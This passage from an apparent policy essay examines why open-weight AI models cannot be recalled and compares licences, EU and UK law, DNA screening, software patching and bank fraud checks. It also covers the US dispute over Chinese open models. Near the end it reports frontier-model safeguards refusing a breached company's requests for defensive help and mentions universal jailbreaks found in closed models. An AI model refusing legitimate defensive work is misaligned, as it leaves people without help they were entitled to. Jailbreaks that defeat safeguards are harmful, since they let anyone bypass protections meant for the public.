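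Removing a popular model would also come too late. noze reports that Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads by 2 September, about a week after the GLM-5.3 files appeared. Unsloth's compressed versions had another 74,544. The model's page later listed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 quantized versions. These figures don't show how many people have the model, since one company may download it many times. But even a few hundred independent copies would be enough to keep it in circulation.

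A site could search for exact re-uploaded copies by their digital fingerprints, as many sites do with illegal images. But quantization changes almost every number in the file, so each of the 37 versions has a different fingerprint, and anyone can produce another in a few hours. The site also can't disable a copy on a private drive, because that copy never has to contact the site again.

Licences have a similar limitation. The GLM-5.3 licence lets almost anyone use, modify and sell the model, but companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before offering it to customers as a service. Z.ai decides the scope of that review. This condition could influence the largest cloud companies, which have lawyers and care about their reputations. A criminal has no reason to obey a licence, and Z.ai would have to identify him before it could sue. The smaller GLM-5.3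 Flash, which is closer to fitting on a home machine, doesn't have this condition.

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open models than on developers of closed ones. Article 53 exempts them from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and share it freely, and must publish the weights and basic information about the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

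It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 would count as such a model. It uses 40 billion parameters per token, so training it on about 42 trillion tokens would pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. For models below the threshold, the open-model exemption removes most of the remaining paperwork.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A hosted model would become unavailable as soon as the provider switched it off. For an open-weight model, the provider could delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it doesn't know who else has one. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on users. The rules can make a cooperative developer more careful before release, but they don't cover a copy that a hobbyist already has.

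### Making possession a crime

A law against possessing a model can apply to copies that people already have. The main example concerns AI tools for producing images of child sexual abuse. Many of these tools are image models that run on an ordinary gaming card. The Crime and Policing Bill, as the British government introduced it in February 2025, would criminalise making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator made or adapted for this purpose, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Anyone who downloaded such a tool before the law took effect would have to delete it or commit a continuing offence.

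Police can enforce a law like this without monitoring everyone's computer, as they already do with laws against possessing the images themselves. An investigation usually begins with evidence from outside the computer, such as a report from a website, a payment, an undercover conversation or another suspect's messages. Officers then get a warrant, seize the computer and search it for model files, training pictures and saved prompts. The offence lets prosecutors charge someone who has the tool even if he has deleted the images or never made any. It also makes selling or sharing specialised tools riskier.

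The offence misses people the police never notice. It also doesn't cover a general-purpose image model that nobody has adapted for abuse, although making illegal images with one is still a crime. To prevent that kind of misuse, the government proposed in November 2025 letting authorised organisations test whether models can produce such images. Existing law had made this testing risky even for well-meaning developers.

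This approach would be hard to extend to language models. A tool made to produce abuse images has no legitimate use for the public, so a ban doesn't harm honest people. Qwen3.8-27B can help a fraudster, but nearly everyone who downloads it has a lawful purpose. Even ARTEX, the program used in many recent break-ins, was intended for authorised security tests. A law on such tools has to depend on the owner's intent, which police can rarely prove from the file alone. A ban on models sold specifically for fraud would be easier to justify, but criminals could use an ordinary model instead.

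### DNA suppliers, software makers and banks

Defences at the point of harm work the same way whether the offender used a local model, a hosted model or no AI at all.

The most promising defence against biological weapons is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This could stop someone who got good advice from a local model but still needs the material. It would miss an order to a supplier that doesn't screen, a sample taken from nature, or a poison that requires no DNA.

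A voluntary system is weak because an offender can choose the least careful supplier. Fortune (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed a public letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Dozens of experts in biology and national security also signed. The AI companies have an interest in a rule that places the duty on another industry, but that doesn't weaken the case for the rule.

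The main defence against hacking is to fix software and install the fixes. Once a computer has the fix for a flaw, attacks on that flaw fail however capable the attacker's model is. The main problem is delay in installing fixes. If 100,000 servers were vulnerable and half of those remaining were updated each week, more than 6,000 would still be vulnerable after four weeks. An agent that can run all night at low cost is well suited to finding them. Automatic updates shorten the delay.

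Open models can help with the repairs. Z.ai offers to scan public software projects for bugs, and Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares that look for flaws in code, according to The Next Web. But updates cannot stop an intruder who has a stolen password, and they do not fix flaws that only the attacker knows about. Old equipment that its manufacturer no longer supports does not receive them.

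Banks can spot patterns of fraud more easily than AI companies can. If twenty victims send money to the same new account, the bank that holds the account can see all twenty payments, even if a local model wrote the scam emails. That bank can freeze the money, and the sending banks can warn customers when the name they entered doesn't match the name on the account.

Banks are more likely to do this if they bear some of the losses. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse people who were tricked into transferring money within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. Such checks miss payments in cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency, and scams that steal personal information instead of money. The $25 million video-call fraud would also have been hard to catch this way, because an authorised employee made the transfers. Requiring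 a second person to confirm large payments by calling a known number would probably have worked better.

Political propaganda has no equivalent checkpoint. Social media companies can remove networks of fake accounts, but a person who publishes AI-written articles under his own name may not be breaking any law or rule.

### The dispute over restricting open models

In the United States, the argument over open models has mostly been about China. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairs compare the models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs fear the same thing will happen with the models and be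 harder to reverse, because people can copy, modify and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from.

The investigation found extensive use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

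Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. These measures could reduce companies' dependence on China, because a government can inspect its contractors, but they would not affect criminals using the same models at home. If the plan succeeded, criminals would have another good model to download, since an American model as capable as Qwen3.8-27B would be just as useful for fraud.

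Developers and users of open models had organised against broader restrictions in July. Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), eventually gathered more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control released weights and modified versions are hard to trace, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix more problems when the weights are public. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would leave a few companies in control of important technology and create single points of failure.

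Nearly 200 American startups warned that a ban on Chinese open models would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). That prediction is probably exaggerated, since some of them could switch to American open models, but DoorDash's estimate suggests that switching can be slow even for a large company.

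Nearly everyone in this dispute has a stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out servers for them. Anthropic, the one leading American developer that had not signed the letter by late July, has never released an open-weight model. It says it opposes a ban, but Masnick (2026) argues in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that its proposals would ban everything that makes such models good. OpenAI signed the letter, but in August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". These positions are compatible if OpenAI objects only to publishing particular models, but they show that supporting open weights in general largely leaves open whether any particular model should be released.

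Safety groups mostly object to releasing specific abilities. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals. The signatories fairly point out that closed models can also fail. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can fix a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

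Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders need public weights or only access to a capable model. Anthropic and OpenAI give approved organisations access to closed models, which in principle helps defenders without giving everyone else the same capabilities. But when Hugging Face was breached in the summer of 2026, the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help, according to Axios, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Better procedures for approving defenders might have prevented this, but a company under attack can't wait for approval, and a small firm or a volunteer who maintains free software may never get it.

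People also disagree about what withholding a model would achieve. If several equivalent models are already public, withholding one more has little effect on attackers and deprives everyone else of a useful tool. Public models can already write fraudulent emails, for example, so restricting new ones for that reason would achieve little. The case for withholding is much stronger when a model would be the first public one with a dangerous skill, especially in biology, where society can't deploy defenses within weeks.

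A sensible policy would therefore test each new model for dangerous skills and compare its abilities with those of models people can already download. A ban on all open models, or on all Chinese ones, would not take that comparison into account. Testing would still depend on developers' cooperation, and an American rule could not compel a company that publishes from China. The White House's voluntary framework for checking frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones.
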